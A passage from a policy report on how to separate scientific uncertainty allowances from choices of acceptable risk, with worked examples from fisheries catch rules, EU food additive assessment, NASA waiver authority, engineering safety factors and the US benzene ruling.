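The formula assumes that the true limit equals *L* · exp(*σZ*), where *Z* is a random draw from the bell curve, so it is as likely to be above *L* as below it. A catch *C* exceeds the true limit whenever *Z* is less than ln(*C*/*L*)/*σ*. If the council sets the probability of this at *P*\*, then ln(*C*/*L*) must equal *σ* · *z*(*P*\*), which rearranges to the formula above.

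For an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes, it gives these catches:

| σ (scientists) | *P*\* (council) | Permitted catch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 9,390 t | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 8,810 t | 11.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 8,820 t | 11.8% |

If the limit starts at 9,390 tonnes, lowering *P*\* to 0.40, which is the council's choice, reduces it by almost exactly as much as doubling σ, which is the scientific committee's. Either change brings the limit to about 8,800 tonnes. Boat owners who see only that figure can't tell whether to complain to the council about its caution or to the scientists about their data, but they can if *P*\* and σ are both published.

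A flat percentage reduction hides this. New England's council has typically set the acceptable catch at 75% of the estimated maximum sustainable yield or a stand-in for it. Taking 25% off an overfishing limit corresponds to a *P*\* of 0.28 if σ is 0.5, but 0.44 if σ is 2. The same reduction can therefore be quite cautious for a well-studied stock but leave a nearly even chance of overfishing a poorly studied one.

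The table uses the σ values that the Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientists recommended in their *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019). They raised σ for the best-assessed stocks from 0.36 to 0.50. The old figure was based on how much estimates of spawning fish varied between successive assessments of the same stocks. The new analysis compared one-year projections and gave 0.439, which the scientists scaled up because it covered only some of the species. They also increased σ by 7.5% of its starting value for each year an assessment ages, so with a *P*\* of 0.45 the reduction grows from 6.1% to 10% by the tenth year.

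Some of this is convention. The scientists use a σ of 1.0 for stocks with weaker assessments and 2.0 for stocks with the weakest. These values are two and four times the σ for the best-assessed stocks, and the scientists carried those multiples over from 2011.

A council cannot set a catch level above the ABC that its scientific committee recommends, but it can always set a lower one (Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council, 2015). The council also votes on σ, though the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) described the council's task as adopting "any new sigma values endorsed by the SSC" (the scientific committee). NMFS, the federal fisheries service, approves the catch limits and is ultimately responsible for them.

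In the Mid-Atlantic, the scientists may, under certain conditions, recommend an ABC that differs from the formula's result. According to the *RFMC Risk Policy Summary Table* (2023), they rarely do.

This design makes it hard for a council to get more fish by disputing the science. When the Pacific scientists raised σ from 0.36 to 0.50, a stock with a *P*\* of 0.45 and a limit of 10,000 tonnes lost about 170 tonnes of permitted catch. A council could have restored that catch by raising *P*\* to about 0.464, but only by voting openly for a higher chance of overfishing.

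If a council sets *P*\* at 0.5, then *z* is zero and the permitted catch equals *L* whatever σ is, so there is no allowance for uncertainty even when little is known about the stock. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists 50% as one of the risk levels that the council may choose for certain stocks, alongside 40% and 30%.

The division between the two numbers can also be unclear. For the Gulf's best-assessed stocks, officials calculate *P*\* from a table that scores the information and uncertainty in the assessment. The scientists' estimate of the overfishing limit already comes with a probability distribution, so uncertainty can count twice. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *CCIEA Team Report on FEP Initiative 4* (2024) discusses ways to use new ecosystem information in setting catches, including adjusting σ or adjusting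 *P*\*. That choice determines whether scientists or council members decide how much the information changes the catch.

A more technical weakness is that scientists estimate σ by comparing assessments with one another, which misses any errors the assessments share. If they all assume the same wrong rate of natural death, their results will agree closely and σ will be too small.

### Food safety in the EU: a separate assessor

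In 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official science, the European Union set up EFSA as a separate body to assess risks from food, an arrangement the Red Book committee had advised against. The European Commission and the member states manage those risks. The Commission has to take EFSA's opinions into account, but it may also weigh other legitimate factors and apply the precautionary principle, so EFSA's figure is not binding.

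The main benefit is that officials who worry about farmers or exports don't supervise the toxicologists. EFSA also publishes its opinions, which makes it awkward for the Commission to approve something against EFSA's advice and claim that the decision is scientific.

The weakness is that the split between EFSA and the Commission doesn't match the split between evidence and acceptable risk. The customary division by 100 already includes part of the level of protection, so in fisheries terms EFSA sets both σ and much of *P*\*. The Commission can refuse an additive or restrict its uses, but the calculation doesn't require it to state what risk it accepts.

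Titanium dioxide, a white colouring, shows how little choice this can leave. In 2021, EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned it from food the following year. In 2023, the joint FAO/WHO expert committee reviewed the additive and saw no need for a numerical limit. EFSA's finding that it could not rule out damage described the evidence, but its conclusion about safety also included a judgment about how much doubt to tolerate. To tolerate more, the Commission would have had to defend selling a food additive that its own assessor had declined to call safe. The ban may well have been right, but if the Commission wanted to decide for itself how much doubt to tolerate, it needed to ask EFSA how likely the damage was, or at least how strong the grounds for suspecting it were.

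The Red Book committee also worried about too much distance between reviewers and regulators, which applies here. EFSA's panels usually work from a written request, and if it is badly worded, they can give a careful answer that is of little use. Regular contact during the work would help, as long as both sides keep a record of it.

### NASA: an authority over waivers

NASA's problem was with exceptions to its requirements. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing seven people each time. Foam from the fuel tank had struck Columbia's wing during launch, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. It found that managers had relied on past success instead of running tests to learn why parts were not meeting their requirements, and that barriers within the agency had stifled professional disagreement.

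Shuttle managers were responsible for the schedule and the budget, and also controlled the technical requirements and the waivers that let a flight go ahead without meeting those requirements. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte at the time as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out the remedy, an independent engineering authority that would maintain all technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. As with the classification of borderline tumours, this matters because nobody investigates an event that engineers have recorded as normal. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility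 for schedule or cost.

This goes well beyond a review. A reviewer comments on somebody else's threshold, whereas this body would own the thresholds.

NASA built a version of it by putting an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. SpaceRef reported that the task group overseeing the return to flight felt that this met the intent of the recommendation. NASA (2004) also described a new Engineering and Safety Center that tests, analyses and reviews technical problems across the agency. NASA has since divided technical authority among engineering, safety and crew health. The people in all these roles still work for an agency whose administrator answers for both mission safety and launch dates.

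The design stops a manager who is behind schedule from quietly waiving a requirement. A drawback is that an authority with no responsibility for cost tends to focus on only one of the two errors in the expected-cost rule. It will be criticized if a spacecraft fails, but has little reason to care about a needless year-long delay. Someone above it has to weigh both errors, and at NASA that is ultimately the administrator.

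A waiver authority also cannot act when nobody knows that a requirement has gone unmet, as happened with Boeing's Starliner capsule. On its first crewed flight in 2024, the crew briefly lost full control when thrusters failed on the approach to the International Space Station, and NasA later brought them home on a different spacecraft. Investigators found that the propulsion system did not meet a requirement that it be able to complete the deorbit burn even after two faults. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch. The investigators also found overlapping roles, unclear governance, and NASA teams who felt shut out of critical decisions.

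SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes a blunter account from Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator. "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds," he wrote, adding that NASA's hands-off management had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. Turcotte could have said much the same in 2003. NASA had the formal power to refuse a waiver but too few engineers who understood the capsule.

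The Orion heat shield was a more public test. In 2022, NASA flew the Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, on the Artemis I mission, and found afterwards that charred material had broken away from the shield in ways nobody had predicted. NASA and an independent review team established that gas had built up inside the shield and cracked it during a long, skipping re-entry. The next capsule already had the same kind of shield. NASA decided to keep it and fly a shorter re-entry path, in effect restoring some of the margin by reducing the time the shield would spend at the temperatures that had caused the damage.

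Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the review team, said in an interview carried by KQ2 that Orion had "a deviant heat shield", but he believed NASA had the problem under control. *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* reports that two members of the team initially opposed flying and that the depth of NASA's testing helped persuade them. The team's final conclusions were unanimous. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut and a heat-shield engineer, was not persuaded and accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette", according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. One critic told Scientific American that NASA knew how to make a different shield, but that using one would have delayed the mission further.

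The independent reviewers changed their minds because of evidence, which is roughly what one would hope for, but the process was weaker in other respects. NASA released the team's report with heavy redactions, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*, so outsiders could learn that the reviewers agreed but could not easily check how much margin they thought was left. Isaacman later invited Camarda and Olivas to question NASA's engineers, but according to The Silicon Graybeard (2026), a space blog, he made clear at the outset that he had already accepted the decision to fly. A meeting on those terms might reassure a critic, but it was unlikely to change the plan. The Red Book committee had wanted panels to report before an agency announced a course of action because it had seen that agencies are less receptive afterwards.

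Artemis II flew in April 2026 and the crew came home safely. That alone is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because a mission with a one-in-ten chance of losing its crew would still bring them home nine times out of ten. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence. NASA counted nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and its engineers had predicted that a shorter path would reduce the damage, so they seem to have understood the problem. But the redactions make it hard for anyone outside NASA to judge whether they left enough margin for what they didn't understand.

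### A remit for the additive panel

A minister who wanted to borrow the best parts of these designs for the food additive might give the panel the following instructions:

1. My goal is that no more than one consumer in 100,000 should suffer liver damage, and I want 95% confidence that the limit meets it. Take both figures as given.
2. Set the allowance for differences between rats and people, and among people. Mark which parts come from data on this additive and which are default factors.
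3. Report the highest daily dose that meets my goal. Also report the doses that would meet a goal of one in 10,000 and one in a million.
4. Check the manufacturer's rat study and its estimates of how much people eat. You may see all the raw data and raise problems that nobody has referred to you.
5. I may set a different limit, but I will publish your figure beside it.
6. Only you may replace a default factor, and you must give your evidence. Only I may allow sales above the limit, for a fixed period and with published reasons.

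The 95% in the first instruction is easy to forget. "One in 100,000" is how much harm the minister will accept, and 95% is how sure the minister wants to be of meeting that goal, which is what *P*\* sets for fish. Suppose the panel's best estimate of the dose that meets the goal is 1 mg/kg, with a σ of 1.4. Under the fisheries formula, the limit is 1 mg/kg if the minister accepts even odds of meeting the goal, and 0.1 mg/kg if the minister wants 95% confidence. If the minister doesn't specify a confidence level, the panel has to choose one, and in this case its choice could change the limit tenfold.

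The fifth instruction leaves the panel's figure non-binding, unlike the scientists' ceiling in fisheries. A fisheries council sets catch limits repeatedly, and people who want larger catches lobby it each time, so a binding ceiling guards against a predictable pressure. Scientists can also compare successive assessments of a stock to see how much their estimates move. A minister ruling on one additive may face pressure from either side, and nobody has a comparable record for liver damage at one in 100,000. The Red Book committee's argument for leaving authority with the officials who must justify the action is therefore stronger for additives. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency may reject the air-quality committee's advice only with an explanation.

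The sixth instruction distinguishes two kinds of exception. The toxicologists decide whether to replace a default factor, because that is a claim about the chemical, while the minister decides whether to allow sales above the limit, because that means accepting more risk. The manufacturer can request either exception but cannot grant it. A company that can both set and waive its own thresholds, as an AI developer may, is in the same position as the shuttle managers before 2003.

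The fourth instruction, which lets the panel raise problems the ministry has not referred to it, is based on the Starliner case. A panel that may examine only what the ministry sends it will probably miss a requirement that everyone else has overlooked. Using this permission takes time and money, because the panel needs people who can read raw laboratory records. The clause is unlikely to achieve much if the ministry won't pay for them.

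## Checking whether a margin is the right size

Under the remit above, a panel starts from the minister's goal and calculates a limit. More often a limit already exists, such as 0.5 mg/kg, and reviewers have to work out how much protection it gives. They can do nearly all of this without an opinion on how much risk people should bear. They look for the stated goal, trace each allowance to its evidence, check for anything counted twice or left out, vary the assumptions, and compare earlier margins with what later happened.

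### Finding the goal

The minister wants no more than one consumer in 100,000 to suffer liver damage, but has not specified how much damage counts. Under the framework from IPCS, the international chemical safety programme, a goal needs three quantities: the size of the effect in one person, the share of people who may have an effect at least that large, and the confidence that the limit achieves this. One of its examples is a dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people lose 5% or more of their red blood cells. Chiu and Slob (2015) published the same scheme in a journal article, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. For the additive, the goal might cover liver lesions that a pathologist would grade as mild or worse. If it covered only severe lesions, the permitted dose could be higher even though the goal was still one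 in 100,000, so reviewers should settle which lesions count before they calculate anything.

IPCS uses "coverage" to mean the confidence that a limit meets its goal. In the previous section, the panel's best estimate of the dose that meets the minister's goal was 1 mg/kg, with a σ of 1.4. The existing limit of 0.5 mg/kg is half that, so on the logarithmic scale it lies ln(2)/1.4, or about 0.5, standard deviations below the best estimate. There is therefore about a 69% chance that the true dose is higher than the limit. This is the limit's coverage, and it is below the 95% the minister asked for.

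### Where the 100 came from

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the highest dose that had no effect on animals by 100. Martin and colleagues have traced the number's later history. The FAO/WHO expert committee on additives, which took it up in 1957, called it arbitrary but adequate. The committee wanted it to cover differences between species, the small number of test animals compared with the human population, the wider range of human diseases, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that additives strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s, toxicologists still used 100 but explained it as ten for differences between species times ten for differences among people. This explanation no longer included uncertain intake or combined effects.

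In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each ten again. One part covers toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a chemical. The other covers toxicodynamics, which is how strongly the tissues react to whatever reaches them. IPCS adopted a modified version in 1994:

| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
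| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 3.16 is the square root of ten. Renwick had proposed 4 and 2.5 for differences among people too, but IPCS thought the two kinds of difference were about the same size and split the ten evenly. Renwick's 4 came from data on an artificial sweetener and six drugs. For five of the seven, the standard deviation among healthy adults was at most 80% of the average. On a normal curve with that spread, the 99th percentile is 2.9 times the average, and he rounded up to 4 because the studies were small. He also acknowledged choosing values that would multiply to 100, to avoid a "cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

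A reviewer who traces these factors to their source therefore finds that they rest on some drug data but were also adjusted a good deal to fit an inherited total. That total might still be about right, but nobody should describe it as a measurement.

*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the EFSA guidance mentioned earlier, keeps the uncertainty factor of 100 for chemicals without data of their own. Where good data exist on one subfactor, assessors should replace only that subfactor.

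If measurements showed that rats clear the additive only 1.5 times as fast as people do, 1.5 would replace the 4.0. The whole factor would fall to 1.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 37.5, and the limit would rise from 0.5 to 1.3 mg/kg. If instead the 4.0 stayed but the people who clear the additive most slowly took eight times as long as a typical person, 8 would replace one of the 3.16s. The factor would then be about 253, and the limit would fall to 0.2 mg/kg.

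Replacements of the second kind can be large. People with certain inherited forms of a liver enzyme called CYP2D6 break down some drugs very slowly, and Martin and colleagues report that protecting 99% of them could require a factor of 52. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to pay for measurements of the first kind but little reason to pay for the second, so reviewers should ask whether anybody looked for slow metabolisers. They should also ask how many volunteers the 1.5 came from, because a chemical-specific number is itself uncertain, and an assessor who treats it as exact removes part of the allowance without saying so.

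### Testing the factors against data

Martin and colleagues tested the factor of 100 by combining two sets of data. One compared the doses of 63 cancer drugs that animals and people could tolerate, and the other recorded how much mostly healthy adults differ in their sensitivity to chemicals. They calculated that 15–20% of chemicals would need a factor larger than 100 if the limit came from a rat study, and 24–36% would if it came from a mouse study.

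These percentages are rough. The cancer drugs were given to seriously ill people, usually by injection and for short periods, whereas people eat additives for decades. Other analyses that Martin and colleagues reviewed estimated that between under 5% and nearly 40% of chemicals need a factor above 100. The estimates vary largely because the analyses assumed different probability distributions. Martin and colleagues do not know whether the choice of chemicals makes the risk look too high or too low. Still, the data are evidence against the common claim that a factor of 100 is a worst case.

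The evidence on the factor of ten for differences among people is easier to compare with a goal. Renwick and a colleague estimated that it doesn't cover about 162 healthy adults in a million. The minister's goal of one in 100,000 allows ten in a million, so by this estimate the factor is too small. It would be more than enough for a goal of one in 1,000.

A tenfold margin can also give more than ten times as much protection against one chemical as against another. Dale Hattis and others estimated how many people would react to a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of them. For a chemical in the middle of their database, the estimate was between 8 and 20 people in 100,000, depending on how they treated differences in intake. To cover 95% of chemicals, they had to raise the estimate to 200 or 300 in 100,000.

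### Counting twice and leaving things out

Many limits are set with a factor much larger than 100. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* covers 46 tolerable daily intakes, 34 of them from animal studies. Of those 34, Japanese assessors used a factor of 1,000 for 21 and 100 for only eight. Assessors add factors when a study was too short, when even its lowest dose caused harm, or when nobody has tested for birth defects. Each added factor may be sensible, but they can overlap.

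For example, assessors who have only a 90-day study usually divide the no-effect dose by an extra 2 to allow for lifetime exposure. Bennekou and colleagues describe an analysis in which the no-effect dose in short rat studies averaged 2.5 times the one in long studies. Much of that gap came from feeding. Laboratories mix the chemical into the feed at a fixed concentration, and rats eat less per kilogram of body weight as they grow. This alone made the average dose for male rats 1.7 times as high in short studies as in long ones. Assessors who correct the dose for this and then still divide by 2 are partly correcting for the same thing twice.

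The guidance has other cases where a factor is unnecessary:

- Assessors who work from the amount of a chemical that builds up inside the body don't need the 4.0, since the measurement already reflects how the animal absorbed and removed it.
- If the evidence comes from people, the ten for differences between species drops out. The other ten can shrink too if the studies included, for example, both sexes, several ethnic groups and people in poor health.
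- If even the lowest dose caused harm, assessors can often fit a curve through all the results and estimate a starting dose from it, with no extra factor. Where they can't, the guidance recommends a factor equal to the gap between doses. Had the additive damaged livers at 50 mg/kg as well as at 150, that factor would be 3 and the limit 0.17.

Omissions are harder to spot because they leave nothing in the file to question. The 100-fold margin once included some allowance for combined effects. In 1981 the FAO/WHO experts on pesticides decided against changing their method to account for them, because the possible combinations were endless and there were few data. Yet if each of 100 chemicals independently harmed one person in 10,000, together they would harm about 1% of people. Martin and colleagues add that the evidence in mammals favours a different model, in which doses add up, so chemicals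 can do harm together even when each is below its own no-effect level. Reviewers of a single additive cannot work out how much it contributes to combined effects, but they can tell the minister that the 100-fold margin no longer allows for them.

They should also check whom the limit covers. EFSA's health-based limits do not apply to babies under 16 weeks old, and data on 44 drugs suggest why. Among premature babies in their first week, 70% took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half a dose. About a quarter of full-term babies took that long in their first two months, and no older children did. A minister would therefore be wrong to allow the additive in infant formula on the grounds that "0.5 is safe for everyone".

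### Multiplying cautious numbers

Manufacturers often complain that regulators pile one cautious assumption on another, and IPCS agrees that this happens. A simple example has three uncertain quantities that are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each has a median of 1 and the same standard deviation *s* on the logarithmic scale.

1. The 95th percentile of each quantity is exp(1.645*s*).
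2. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives exp(4.935*s*).
3. The logarithm of the product has a variance of 3*s*², so its standard deviation is √3 × *s*, or 1.732*s*.
4. The result in step 2 is therefore 4.935/1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile of the product.

The spread *s* cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on how uncertain the three quantities are. If the 95th percentile of each quantity is a tenfold allowance, multiplying the three allowances gives 1,000, but the 95th percentile of the product is only 54. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence and divided by 1,000 would have set the limit more than 18 times lower than necessary.

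The complaint depends on each allowance being at the 95th percentile, which the evidence in the previous part gives reason to doubt. Multiplying three allowances at the 80th percentile gives a combined margin at about the 93rd, but multiplying three at the 40th gives one at the 33rd. Combining allowances that are each slightly too small therefore makes the shortfall worse.

The 99.8th percentile figure also depends on the three quantities being independent. Someone with liver disease may clear the additive slowly and also have a liver that is easier to damage. If each pair of quantities has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the product of the three 95th percentiles is at the 98th percentile instead. If the quantities always rise and fall together, the product is at the 95th percentile, so multiplying adds no extra caution.

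IPCS also notes that a chemical with more gaps in its data collects more factors, so its limit tends to be more cautious, and regulators may end up concentrating on the chemicals with the worst data instead of those that do the most harm. IPCS recommends combining whole distributions instead of single cautious values, and provides a spreadsheet for this. *APROBA PLUS manual 2.0* (2025) describes a version from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, that also plots the uncertainty in people's intake. Regulators have been slow to switch. Bennekou and colleagues recommend only that EFSA look into probabilistic methods, and according to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, the US Environmental Protection Agency has yet to codify one.

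Combining distributions also shows reviewers which assumptions matter. The panel's σ of 1.4 for the additive might be made up of 1.2 for differences among people, 0.6 for differences between rats and people, and 0.4 for the rat study itself. Independent uncertainties add as squares, and 1.44 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.96, which is 1.4². Differences among people account for nearly three quarters of the total. If the best estimate stayed at 1 mg/kg, a perfect rat study would raise the dose that meets the goal with 95% confidence from 0.10 to only 0.11 mg/kg, while human data that halved the uncertainty about differences among people would raise it to 0.21. A manufacturer who offers to repeat the rat study would therefore do better to spend the money on human data.

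### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers have had a similar argument about safety factors. They usually define a safety factor as the largest load a structure can bear divided by the load it carries. US rules require a factor of 1.5 for aircraft, and some spacecraft have used 1.4. Both apply to the highest load that engineers expect in service, although the arithmetic is easier with averages.

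A beam with an average strength of 150 and an average load of 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. It fails when the load exceeds the strength. If the two vary independently along bell curves, the gap between them averages 50, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Standard deviation of the gap | Average gap in standard deviations | Chance of failure |
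|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 25 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 12 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.04% |

Both beams have a safety factor of 1.5, but the first is about 50 times as likely to fail. To make it as safe as the second without reducing the variation, engineers would have to raise its average strength to 183, which would give it a safety factor of 1.83. A reviewer who knows only that the factor is 1.5 can't tell whether the margin is wide or narrow, just as a toxicologist can't tell from a factor of 100 alone.

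For this reason, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued that no single value of the safety factor means much to an engineer, and that the probability of failure should replace it. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed keeping a factor for incomplete knowledge and stating the allowable risk separately. This is close to this report's division between uncertainty allowance and level of protection.

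### Dangers outside the calculation

The 0.04% figure is reliable only if the calculation included every important cause of failure. Suppose one beam in 500 has a bad weld that halves its average strength to 75, and nobody thought to include bad welds. Such a beam would fail about 95% of the time. The true chance of failure across all the beams would then be about 0.23%, more than five times the calculated figure. A factor of 3 would have protected people from this unforeseen problem, because a badly welded beam would still have an average strength of 150 and be as safe as a sound beam under a factor of 1.5.

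Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that probabilistic analysis is very useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability, and conclude that the two methods complement each other. Engineers seem to act as if they agree. Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes in *Reliability based structural design* that the probabilistic approach should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, yet in practice engineers still add other safeguards, such as designing for robustness.

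The strongest objection to replacing the factor of 100 with a calculated distribution is that the distribution leaves out unknown dangers. A rat study can miss an effect that occurs only in people, and no σ estimated from other rat studies will include it. But this objection doesn't help determine how large the factor should be, because unknown dangers can be used to defend a factor of 3 or 30. Extra strength in a structure also doesn't protect against some dangers, such as a fire or a load from an unexpected direction. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* treats these rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not as standards for whether the decision is right. On that view, a design that satisfies the rule could still be a bad one. People use the rules partly for their simplicity and partly because they cannot or will not wait for more data.

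Reviewers can make this part of a margin easier to judge by describing what it would withstand. For example, they could say that the beam would survive a mistake that cut its strength by a quarter, but probably not one that cut it by half. Another engineer can check that claim. The additive's reviewers could say whether the limit would still meet the goal if people turned out to be thirty times as sensitive as rats instead of ten. The decision-maker then decides how many such surprises to guard against.

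### Comparing past margins with what happened

Past errors offer some evidence about how often calculations leave something out. The Harvard physicist Alexander Shlyakhter compared reported uncertainties with the actual errors in repeated measurements of the same physical quantities, national population projections and forecasts for the US energy sector. He described the chance of large errors with an exponential curve, which falls more slowly than a bell curve. He suggested widening reported ranges by a default safety factor taken from the historical record in the same field.

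On a bell curve, the chance of an error greater than three standard deviations is about 0.3%. If the chance instead shrank as e⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the number of reported standard deviations, it would be 5%. A range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would then have to be about one and a half times as wide as on a bell curve.

Such records are scarcer for health limits. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* notes that weather and population forecasters base their ranges on past errors, while people who assess environmental risks often calculate upper limits from theory without checking them against outcomes. Cancer drugs are a partial exception, since doctors eventually find out what dose patients can tolerate. Martin and colleagues include a comparison of 61 such drugs. The dose that killed a tenth of the animals was more than ten times the highest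 dose patients could tolerate for 37% of drugs in mice, 19% in rats and 3% in dogs. A lethal dose is a poor substitute for a no-effect dose, so these figures don't give the failure rate of the factor of ten, but they do suggest that reviewers should expect mouse data to underestimate human sensitivity more often than dog data does.

For most additives, the absence of visible harm is very weak evidence that the margin is large enough. In a country of 60 million people who all eat the additive, a risk of one in 100,000 means 600 cases of liver damage. If one person in 1,000 has the same damage from other causes, doctors would already be seeing 60,000 cases, and changes in diagnosis and drinking habits could easily hide an extra 1%. Even a risk several times higher than the minister's goal might go unnoticed. Before reviewers treat the absence of visible harm as evidence for a margin, they should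 work out whether anyone would have noticed if the margin had been too small.

### When nobody has stated a goal

If a minister asks whether a limit of 0.5 is "safe" without saying what "safe" means, reviewers can still estimate the risk at that limit. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty* lists this as one use of probabilistic analysis, along with deriving a dose from a target risk. Reviewers can then compare the limit with several possible goals and leave the choice among them open.

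To produce such a table for the additive, the panel needs to know how sensitivity varies among people. If it follows a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, and the panel is equally uncertain about every row (σ = 1.4), the results are:

| Possible goal | Best estimate of the dose that meets it | Confidence that 0.5 meets it | Dose that meets it with 95% confidence |
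|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 mg/kg | 86% | 0.23 mg/kg |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 mg/kg | 78% | 0.15 mg/kg |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 mg/kg | 69% | 0.10 mg/kg |
| 1 in a million | 0.71 mg/kg | 60% | 0.07 mg/kg |

The reviewers can now say that 0.5 probably meets all four goals, but they cannot be 95% confident that it meets any of them. A minister deciding whether to keep the limit for this additive therefore has to think harder about how sure to be than about how many cases to accept, which might not have been obvious beforehand.

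Some findings do not depend on the goal. If assessors counted the length of the rat study twice, correcting the mistake raises the limit by the same proportion in every row. If the heaviest consumers eat only 0.02 mg/kg a day, they are below every dose in the last column, and the choice of goal makes no practical difference unless people eat more. In the earlier example, the average consumer ate 0.1 mg/kg, so the choice does matter. Running the same calculation for similar additives would also show whether the ministry's limits are consistent with one another.

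Sometimes the data are too sparse even for this, and any table would be mostly made up. The reviewers should then say that they cannot check the size of the margin, list what the margin does and does not allow for, and describe the largest error they are confident it would absorb. They should not call the limit "adequate" or "excessive", because they would then be choosing the goal that the minister left out.

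## Deciding whether a precautionary threshold is unjustified

Reviewers who have no goal to work from should not call a limit "excessive", but they may still be able to call it unjustified. Suppose a minister makes the precautionary cut from the first section, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 mg/kg because of tests on cells in a dish, and the manufacturer complains that the new limit has no scientific basis. The manufacturer might mean that nobody has explained how the additive could harm a living person, or that 0.05 doesn't follow from the cell results. A toxicologist could check either claim. But the manufacturer might mean only that it would accept more risk than the minister would.

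Courts and trade tribunals have had to tell these complaints apart because they usually have the power to hear only the first two. Their rulings interpret particular laws and don't bind reviewers elsewhere. But the judges, much like a review panel, had to test a cautious decision without substituting their own tolerance for risk.

### Benzene in American workplaces

Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol, and heavy exposure to it causes leukaemia. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, and in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. Industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

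In the Court's main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) explained that the evidence of harm was strong at high exposures and thin at 10 ppm. Nobody disputed that 25–40 ppm could cause blood disorders. A government study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, but the interim report wrongly put past exposures at 0–15 ppm, and OSHA later conceded that the study didn't show leukaemia below 25 ppm. That left a Dow Chemical study that found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2–9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not consider this proof, since all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and nobody in more heavily exposed jobs had died of leukaemia.

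OSHA did not derive 1 ppm from these studies. It used a general policy for substances that cause cancer:

1. Benzene causes cancer in people.
2. Industry has not proved that any level of exposure is safe.
3. OSHA therefore assumes that every level above zero carries some risk.
4. Where no level is known to be safe, the law requires the lowest limit that industry can feasibly meet.
5. That limit is 1 ppm.

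This argument does not depend on how many workers would get leukaemia at 10 ppm. When OSHA invited comments on its proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Stevens held that the law required "safe" workplaces, not risk-free ones. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find it more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk of material harm to health.

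Stevens gave OSHA a lot of freedom in making that finding. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from petrol fumes significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between them, which Stevens and the dissenting judges agreed would be largely a policy decision. It could also make cautious assumptions about carcinogens and risk protecting workers too much, if reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. The new limit would have cost about $266 million in equipment and reduced the exposure of about 35,000 workers, but Stevens did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits.

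OSHA may not have needed much to satisfy Stevens. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that rate would give 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk in his petrol example. OSHA could have accepted the estimate and explained why it considered the risk significant. Instead it rejected the estimate and repeated that no level was safe.

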